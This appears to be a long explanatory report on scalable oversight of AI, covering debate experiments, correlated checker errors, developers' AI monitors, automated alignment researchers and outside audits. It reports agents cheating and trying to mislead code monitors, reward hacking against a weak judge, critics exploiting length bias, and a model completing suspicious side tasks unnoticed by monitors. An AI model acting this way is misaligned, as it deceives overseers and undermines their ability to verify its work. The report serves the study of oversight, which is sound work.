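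Suppose the target is 400 points ahead of the checker in general ability, and both roles benefit equally from that ability. If the checker would have a 400-point advantage against an equally capable target, a single step succeeds half the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps raises the overall success rate to 58% (76% per step), but splitting it into four lowers it to 52%. If neither role has an advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. A chain of checkers therefore helps only if the checker's job is easier than the target's.

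For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps and the resulting chance of success at a general gap of 400.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge contributes almost nothing, although debate looks much safer than the other three games. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

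These figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. Instead of running the nested scheme, Engels and colleagues played single steps and multiplied the estimated chances, which assumes that failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the targets were deceptive because they were instructed to deceive, not because training had made them deceptive. In Debate, the two debaters never colluded against the judge. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the simulated escape was much easier than a real one would be.

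The games also leave out the step the nested scheme most depends on, which is promoting the target model to check the next model. A checker wins by finding a backdoor, but that doesn't make the model that wrote the backdoor fit to be a checker. Before promoting the target, a developer needs evidence that it will behave well in that role, and win rates in these games don't provide that evidence.

### Debate before human judges

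The theorems about debate assume ideal debaters, so only experiments can show whether debates between real models help real judges. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online for five experiments. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and each had one true and one false answer. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. For comparison, another group questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was false half the time. Researchers call this *consultancy*.

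Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but guessing would give 50%, so part of it only brought the debate group up to the level of guessing. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and with about 100 people in each, that difference could be due to chance.

Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further. Confidence was also a useful signal of accuracy. Of the participants who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, but they gave only about a quarter of the answers. A developer could act on such judges' confident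 verdicts and send the remaining cases to a better checker, if one exists.

### Debate before AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with less consistent results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the topic, to imitate the people who started out wrong. Debate then made Sonnet 4 slightly worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%. We may learn little about persuasion from this, since a model may keep defending a belief just because it was told to hold it.

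*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains more specifically when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. Because the critic could agree, neither copy had to argue for something false. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, with hidden tests and answer grids providing the ground truth.

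Each judge's score was the average of how well it identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, compared with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed, and made no difference for the other two.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. For example, gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarize the critic's objection rather than test it. In all five pairs, the critic's advantage and the judge's own testing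 were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Adding a second, independent model that argued for its own solution didn't help much, which suggests that the judge benefited from the objection rather than the extra computation.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge will check the critic's claims, before using debate. This is sensible, but the first test requires problems with known answers, so it can't be done on tasks where nobody can tell right solutions from wrong ones.

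### When a model trains against its judge

A judge that works well in a single test may fail when a model trains on its verdicts, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to monitor training.

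When the judge read the solutions alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the votes set the rewards. For example, if six votes went to the solution, its author earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer with the critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

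The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. However, the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of its training on the critic, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalizing criticisms that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated error. They think debate training will probably produce critics that fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. They could see the problem and adjust the limit because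 they had the correct answers. On a task without known answers, it would be hard to tell whether a critic was winning by finding real faults or by being verbose.

### Whether criticizing a criticism is easier

If judging a proof is easier than writing one, perhaps judging a criticism of the proof is easier still. People could then supervise work beyond their ability by judging criticisms of it, criticisms of those criticisms, and so on until the task was easy enough. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, with 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered the questions. Others saw two of these answers with their reasoning, criticized them, and gave their own answers. At the next level, participants saw both answers and two criticisms, then gave their own answers.

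Accuracy rose at each level, but people at the higher levels also used more work by others. A fairer test would compare the higher levels with a vote among several first-level critics, using the same total effort. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Subject | One person answering | One critic | Vote among critics, similar total effort | Critic of the criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
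| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so the critic of the criticisms beat the vote by between two and three questions in mathematics, by fewer than two in figure puzzles, and by less than one in English reading and the civil service exam. The two scores were the same in Chinese reading. The work seemed easier at this level, since participants were usually faster and more confident, but the evidence that a second level beats a vote among critics is weak.

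The participants also criticized answers from AI models on questions where the models outperformed them. On difficult mathematics questions, people working alone scored 43.8% and the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 63.3%. People criticizing the model's answers scored 68.8%, people judging the model's criticisms of its own answers scored 70.3%, and people one level higher scored 65.6%. So people can improve on the work of a model that outperforms them, but the gain didn't keep growing with each added level.

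AI critics did much worse. Wen and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, pairs of answers to questions that were hard for it. When both answers were right, it nearly always kept the right answer. When only one was right, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time, and when both were wrong, it recovered the right answer 1.1% of the time. After two further levels of criticism, the recovery rate was still below 2%. Current models are far stronger and may do better, but the result shows how a chain of critics can fail when the answers at one level agree on an error and the next level inherits it.

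### How an attached account changes a verdict

AI agents often deliver work with an account of the sources they consulted and the checks they made. The account may be untrue, and a judge who reads "I verified every requirement" may check less carefully. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such accounts affect AI judges in *Beyond Accuracy*.

They used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well a judge distinguishes flawed work from sound work and how readily it rejects work of any kind. Two rates are needed, the share of flawed work the judge rejects (the hit rate) and the share of sound work it rejects (the false-alarm rate). They give two measures:

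d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling flawed work from sound work. The judge leans towards rejection if c is negative and towards approval if c is positive. Three invented judges show the difference between d′ and c, with accuracy calculated on equal amounts of flawed and sound work.

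| Judge | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| B | 98% | 30% | 2.58 | −0.76 | 84% |
| C | 98% | 10% | 3.34 | −0.39 | 94% |

Judge B catches more flaws than judge A only because it rejects more work, both sound and flawed. Judge C is better at distinguishing between the two.

In the experiment, an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good food. The restaurant either met them all or failed exactly one. Five AI judges saw the request, the candidate restaurants, a set of customer reviews and the recommendation. The recommendation came with no account, a short one, a detailed one, or a detailed one with an added claim that the assistant had rechecked a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was false. The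 experiment used 19 tasks with repeated runs and produced 4,551 usable verdicts.

The judges rejected over 99% of the wrong recommendations whether or not there was an account, but as the accounts became more detailed, the judges also rejected more of the correct ones. In the version where reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The accounts made the judges more suspicious without making them much better at telling good recommendations from bad. Their d′, which measures that ability, was 2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the most detailed one.

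About 60% of these false alarms included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this objection and greatly reduced the false alarms. Three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew. They tended to treat a requirement as failed when no review confirmed it. The accounts barely affected two Claude models. They affected Qwen3-Next most, and its average confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

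Whether such suspicion is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of the work is flawed, the detailed account is worth using only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of the work were flawed, a missed error would have to be nearly 1,500 times as bad, given the same rates.

The result is limited because the judge always had the evidence against a wrong recommendation. The judges caught almost every error without an account, so the experiment couldn't have shown much improvement, and we can't tell from it whether a good account can hide an error that is hard to find. Elasky's experiments suggest that it might. On the harder tasks, judges who read the proposer's defence of its solution became more willing to approve both right and wrong solutions. These results give some support to Sumner's choice in the Bun project to keep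 the author's reasoning from the reviewers. They don't show that this is always best, because an account can also point a judge to evidence it would have missed.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

A judge can also be biased when it is given only the work to assess. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models can recognize text they have written and tend to rate it above text from other sources. One explanation for this *self-preference* is that a model's own writing is more familiar to it. But a model's own answer may be the best one, so researchers have to know which answers are good before they can separate bias from accurate judgement.

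*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found that AI judges also favour other models whose mistakes resemble theirs. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree 82% of the time even if their errors are independent, mostly because both are right. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what the models' accuracy alone would produce. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A second model is therefore less likely to catch the mistakes that better models still make.

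Even a judge from another developer may share a model's mistakes. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same errors. Human programmers also share mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 people or teams wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem reports that in two 2026 preprints, researchers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found many shared failures.

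In Carro's debate study, discussion among AI judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not raise it in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges who held the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who held the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mix of developers may not be the only reason for the difference, because the judges in the mixed panels also had fictional personal backgrounds and started out more accurate.

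### How much a second checker adds

The value of a second checker can be calculated. Suppose each of two checkers misses a fault with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. Then:

probability that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both checkers would miss a fault if they were independent, and the second is the extra risk from shared errors. If each checker misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% of them when *r* = 0 and 5.5% when *r* = 0.5. In the second case, if one checker misses a fault, the other has a 55% chance of missing it too.

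Adding more checkers may not solve this. *r* would equal 0.5, for example, if the checkers acted as a single checker on half of the faults and independently on the rest. Ten such checkers would all miss about 5% of faults, whereas ten independent ones would all miss only one in ten billion. This fits the theorem that an added checker lets a group tell more cases apart only if it draws a distinction the others miss.

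Shared errors are also hard to see in ordinary use. Here is what would happen to 100 faults if each checker missed 10% of them.

| | Independent (*r* = 0) | Correlated (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkers catch the fault | 81 | 85.5 |
| Only one catches it | 18 | 9 |
| Both miss it | 1 | 5.5 |

A developer sees only the first two rows. The correlated checkers agree more often and catch more of the same faults, so they look more reliable, although they let through over five times as many faults. A developer who assumed that the checkers were independent could estimate the last row from the first two. This estimate is correct for the independent checkers (9 × 9 ÷ 81 = 1), but for the correlated ones it is about 0.2 (4.5 × 4.5 ÷ 85.5), when the true number is 5.5.

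Finding the true number requires knowing about the faults that both checkers missed. Ghanem proposes a measure for when one model writes code and another reviews it. The measure divides the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. If the reviewer misses 30% of the author's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The ratio describes a particular pair of models, so a reviewer can be nearly independent of one author and closely correlated with another. A human reviewer can also lose her independence by reading the AI's verdict before forming her own.

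Independence between checkers is therefore a matter of degree, and people can measure it only where they have ground truth. With 1,000 planted faults, a developer would expect about 10 to get past both checkers if *r* = 0 and about 55 if *r* = 0.5, so she could easily tell the two cases apart. But her estimate of *r* would apply only to faults like the ones she planted. For faults that nobody knows how to plant or recognize, she would have to assume a value of *r*.

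## How AI developers rely on AI checkers in practice

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. AI models now do much of the work behind these reports, such as repairing the test software, grading answers and reading transcripts that people don't have time to read. People still decide whether to release the model, but another model has already processed much of the evidence they use.

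### From Claude Opus 4.6 to its successors

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company ran all the tests itself except those it credits to outsiders. An automated audit examined thousands of transcripts for bad behaviour. Staff teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, which a separate internal team criticized. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's safety policy then made the decision. The outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two private organizations, Apollo Research and Andon Labs.

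Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 "extensively" to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how it is measured, and that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand. It considered the risk small because it believes models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own, and because it found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6.

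The second reason is partly circular, because Opus 4.6 had helped to repair the software that produced some of the evidence. If the model had hidden a motive and weakened the tests, Anthropic might also have found nothing. The outsiders' results help to the extent that the outsiders used their own software. Anthropic could also run a model with a planted motive through the repaired software and check whether the tests still expose it. That test wouldn't reveal a change that protects only Opus 4.6, so somebody would still have to read the changes.

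Anthropic relied mainly on people to answer the important question of whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could easily have ruled this out if the model's benchmark scores had been low enough, but they had roughly reached the threshold, so the company turned to staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 participants thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff, their answers would be compatible with up to 17% of staff thinking otherwise, and the survey can't establish whose opinion is right.

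METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model Anthropic had developed in the meantime.

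By then, Opus 4.6 had become a checker. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a web page summarizing its role in the Mythos Preview system card, lists it as a judge of mathematical proofs, a grader and a reviewer of transcripts. It was also the baseline for comparing Mythos Preview's abilities and behaviour. Anthropic concluded that a later release, Claude Opus 4.8, was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview and that the risk of catastrophe remained low.

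This resembles the nested scheme that Engels and colleagues modelled, in which each approved model checks the next. An error in assessing one model can affect the assessments of its successors. People also use each model between releases and may notice faults that the tests missed, but everyday use is less likely to reveal a motive that a model has reason to hide.

### An index rated by the models it measures

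In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

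Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Transformer describes a study that found language models tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are. If the raters similarly overstated AI's contribution, the 26% figure would be too high.

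A steady bias of that kind is unlikely to explain the whole rise since February. But the records may also have changed over those months, for instance if staff began to describe their work with AI in more detail. People could test the figure by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' ratings. With 400 tasks, they could estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points. They would still be comparing judgements, because no one can measure exactly when an AI stops collaborating and starts leading.

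Anthropic also reported how it monitors its agents. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system reads transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

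Human reviewers therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Business Today reports that the monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand, so it must be reading between 50 and 100 million a week. Reviewers can identify false alarms from the 50 cases, but to find faults the monitor missed, they would have to read transcripts it passed. If they read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in a thousand contained a fault they could recognize. With 50 million transcripts a week, almost 50,000 could still contain such a fault.

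### Automated alignment researchers

Some developers also want AI agents to find ways to make other models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten problems, such as deception or flattery, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes.

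Between three and five benchmarks measured progress on each problem. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 50% to 90% has closed 80% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method that does poorly on any one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. The best methods scored from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

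The agents never saw the test questions, and they didn't know that each problem had a further, hidden benchmark. On that benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, an automated audit in which AI models converse with the target and grade its behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on this test too, with few exceptions.

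| Check | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Keeping the hidden benchmark from the agents | The computer's operating system |
| Approving each method's code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Scoring the benchmarks | Fixed rules for some, AI judges for others |
| Testing the chosen methods in conversation | AI models, through Petri |
| Looking for cheating afterwards | An AI monitor, then Claude Opus 4.8 |

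Chen and colleagues argue that this work is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That argument is good where a fixed rule does the scoring, but weaker where another model grades the answers, because a method could succeed by producing text that AI judges score highly. The same model also served as the agents, the code monitor and the final reviewer of cheating, so they may have shared blind spots.

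The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories. None of the 39 became the reported method for any problem. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitors might do much worse against agents that were.

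The agents also beat 28 experienced human researchers, whose ideas covered seven of the ten problems. But the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of the winning score is probably luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

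In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This setup is closer to how a developer might use a current model to train its successor. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Petri both guided the search and measured the result, so the score may partly reflect how well Sonnet 5 had learned what scores well on this audit.

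### Reading a model's written reasoning

The monitor used to detect cheating read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. This kind of monitoring checks an agent without explaining how it works, since a monitor can flag a sentence like "I'll disguise this data" without any information about how the network computed the plan.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers have to test separately whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to its computation and whether it is *monitorable*. Monitorability is whether a particular checker can use the text or the answer to detect a behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases the checker hasn't seen before. It depends on the checker as well as the target, so faithful reasoning may be neither necessary nor sufficient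 for detecting the behaviour.

Their first experiment shows a monitor failing for reasons other than unfaithful text. An open model analysed code for security holes, and the researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with reporting a hole. Suppressing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen patterns, which is some evidence that the written step reflected real computation. The monitor, a jury of three OpenAI models, then received the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer, and judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. It matched human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%.

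The jury was especially poor at rejecting plausible mistakes. Across three target models, it rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one that it accepted, the target claimed that a hidden end-of-text marker would make a program reserve too little memory when copying a string. But the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same marker, so the problem can't arise that way. More faithful reasoning wouldn't have helped, because the jury already had the information it needed to find the mistake.

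In the second experiment, the researchers added a false claim to each of 398 questions, saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. The target model chose that answer on 112 of them. On a balanced sample of 22 cases, a monitor correctly identified every answer that the claim had changed. But it had been given the correct answers, and a rule based only on the target's final answer would have done equally well. The target's reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of the sampled cases, but seven attempts to locate the claim's influence within the network failed to find a compact mechanism. So the experiment didn't show whether the reasoning faithfully reflected the claim's effect.

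Li and colleagues propose that developers state which property they claim, what the checker read, and which steps in the argument they tested and which they assumed. They also point out that developers can't certify a monitor by its agreement with human labels if the monitor may be better than people. Researchers then need another source of ground truth, such as running an attack on the code to see whether the claimed security hole is real.

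Companies sometimes release a summary of a model's reasoning in place of the original text, and the summary can leave out hesitations and corrections that a monitor would need. An outsider who reads the summary has to trust whatever produced it. Monitoring results for one model also may not apply to the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased.

### What outsiders can inspect

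Outside evaluators can test a model themselves, review a developer's report, or examine the developer's internal data. In 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's findings on uncutnews.ch, dates the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff had access to training measurements, results for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews.

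Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it did so to withhold details that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

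METR's access led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report and other internal data, so it had more information than readers of the published version.

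Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organizations. They would have access comparable to its internal risk teams' and would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as the research index.

| Outside check | What the evaluators can inspect | What they take from the developer on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The model's behaviour in their own tests | That the model they receive is the one the developer will release |
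| Review of a risk report | The argument and the evidence supplied with it | That the evidence is accurate and omits nothing important |
| METR's autumn assessment | Internal data and what staff say in interviews | That the records and the staff's answers are complete and correct |
| Embedded evaluators, as planned | Internal processes, systems and data | That those systems record what matters, and that access will continue |

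Embedded evaluators would have an important advantage if they could draw their own random sample of transcripts instead of reading those the developer's monitor had selected. But they couldn't read tens of millions of transcripts a week, so they would probably need AI to search them, and their conclusions would then depend on that AI too.

These arrangements are mostly voluntary. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, although some early legal requirements for transparency exist. Companies can also commit to act under certain conditions, but they usually judge for themselves whether those conditions have been met. Anthropic's policy in February 2026 required that if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher,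 the company would identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic wasn't certain that Opus 4.6 fell below that threshold, so it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage.

If the law required audits, a developer could not decline one. How much an audit revealed would still depend on whether auditors could choose their own evidence, question staff and publish their findings.

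### Faults that nobody found

Records from real use show which checks a developer ran and which faults were found, but not how many faults escaped every check. A bug that quietly corrupts data or weakens a safety test may never cause a noticeable incident, and so may never be recorded. People also have limited time to look for such bugs. Human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

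The count of 39 cases of cheating by automated researchers has the same limitation. If the monitors caught only one case in ten, the true total is about 390. Researchers could estimate the catch rate by planting cheating attempts among the transcripts.

A fall in alarms from one model to the next is just as hard to interpret, because the newer model may behave better or may be better at avoiding the monitor. The second explanation is a real possibility, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors.

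## Arguments about when to hand work over to AI without full verification

A developer who suspects that some faults have escaped every check still has to decide whether to use the model. Decision theory offers a simple rule for this. Suppose that relying on a model brings a gain of B if the model is trustworthy and a loss of L if it isn't, and that not relying on it brings neither. If *p* is the probability that the model is trustworthy, the average result of relying on it is

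*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × L

which is greater than zero only if

*p* > L ÷ (L + B)

If the possible loss from handing work over to an AI equals the possible gain, the probability *p* that the handover goes well must be at least 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, *p* must be at least 99%. Under this rule, people can rely on work without checking all of it, as long as they have enough evidence that *p* meets the threshold set by the stakes. Most of the disagreement is about how to estimate *p*, which the rule doesn't explain.

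### What moves the bar

A developer needs less confidence in an AI before handing work over to it if the damage it might do can be undone. If the developer can recover 90% of a loss of 99B, where B is the benefit of a successful handover, the remaining loss is 9.9B and the confidence required falls from 99% to about 91%. An agent that edits files with good backups therefore needs less evidence in its favour than one that also manages the backups.

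Reducing the stakes lowers the bar only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. Putting a model in charge of one server instead of a hundred might divide both by 100. That would leave the bar at 99%, although the developer would be more likely to survive a mistake and learn from it. Taking away the model's permission to delete data could remove most of the loss and very little of the gain.

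Partial checks can help in two ways. A monitor that stops nine out of ten harmful actions reduces the expected loss, as backups do. Passing a test before deployment instead raises *p*. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that a model is trustworthy, and the model passes a test that trustworthy models always pass and untrustworthy ones pass one time in ten. The odds that it is trustworthy rise from 9:1 to 90:1, or 98.9%, just short of the bar. Passing a second test of the same quality would raise the probability well above the bar, but not if the same untrustworthy models pass both tests.

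Not using the model may also cause harm. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI will greatly speed up the development of more capable models while the work of making them safe still depends on a small number of slow humans. If the harm from not relying on AI is D, the bar becomes (L − D) ÷ (L + B). With L = 99B and D = 50B, it falls from 99% to 49%. A company that wants to go ahead can therefore justify it by choosing a high estimate of D. It could also reduce D by developing more capable models more slowly. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if AI takes over much of the safety research.

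Often the alternative to relying on a model is relying on people, who also make mistakes. If a human team would get a decision right 80% of the time, with the same gain and loss, a model does better whenever it is right more than 80% of the time. This threshold is much lower than 99%, but it is the right one only if somebody is going to do the work anyway. With L = 99B, a model that is right 85% of the time loses 14B on average and the human team loses 19B, so leaving the work undone is better than using either.

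### Replacing human researchers

People most often discuss handing over *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Carlsmith's goal is an AI that can safely do this work at least as well as the best human experts, possibly under human supervision. He distinguishes this from a full "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. He notes that Joshua Clymer's analysis from the same year is about an AI that developers trust to replace human researchers.

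Such a replacement can happen without anyone deciding on it. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, they do the equivalent of 5,000 working days. A manager may still have to approve each release, but she would be unlikely to find out if the agents had falsified their safety results.

The case for replacing the researchers with AI compares the AI with those researchers, and it has two conditions. The capability condition is that the AI must be better than the researchers at everything the job requires, including noticing where it might be wrong. Developers can test much of this by watching the AI work. They could also train a model on data that leaves out a couple of years of research, then use the missing research as ground truth to check whether the model makes the same discoveries. This test is expensive, so developers could run it only a few times.

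The trust condition is that the AI must be about as safe as it appears in tests and stay that way until the job is finished. The argument for expecting this is that good behaviour usually carries over between similar situations, so a sudden change for the worse would be surprising unless something intelligent caused it, such as an outside attacker or the model itself. If developers can rule out attackers and show that the model isn't pretending, they can therefore expect its good behaviour to continue.

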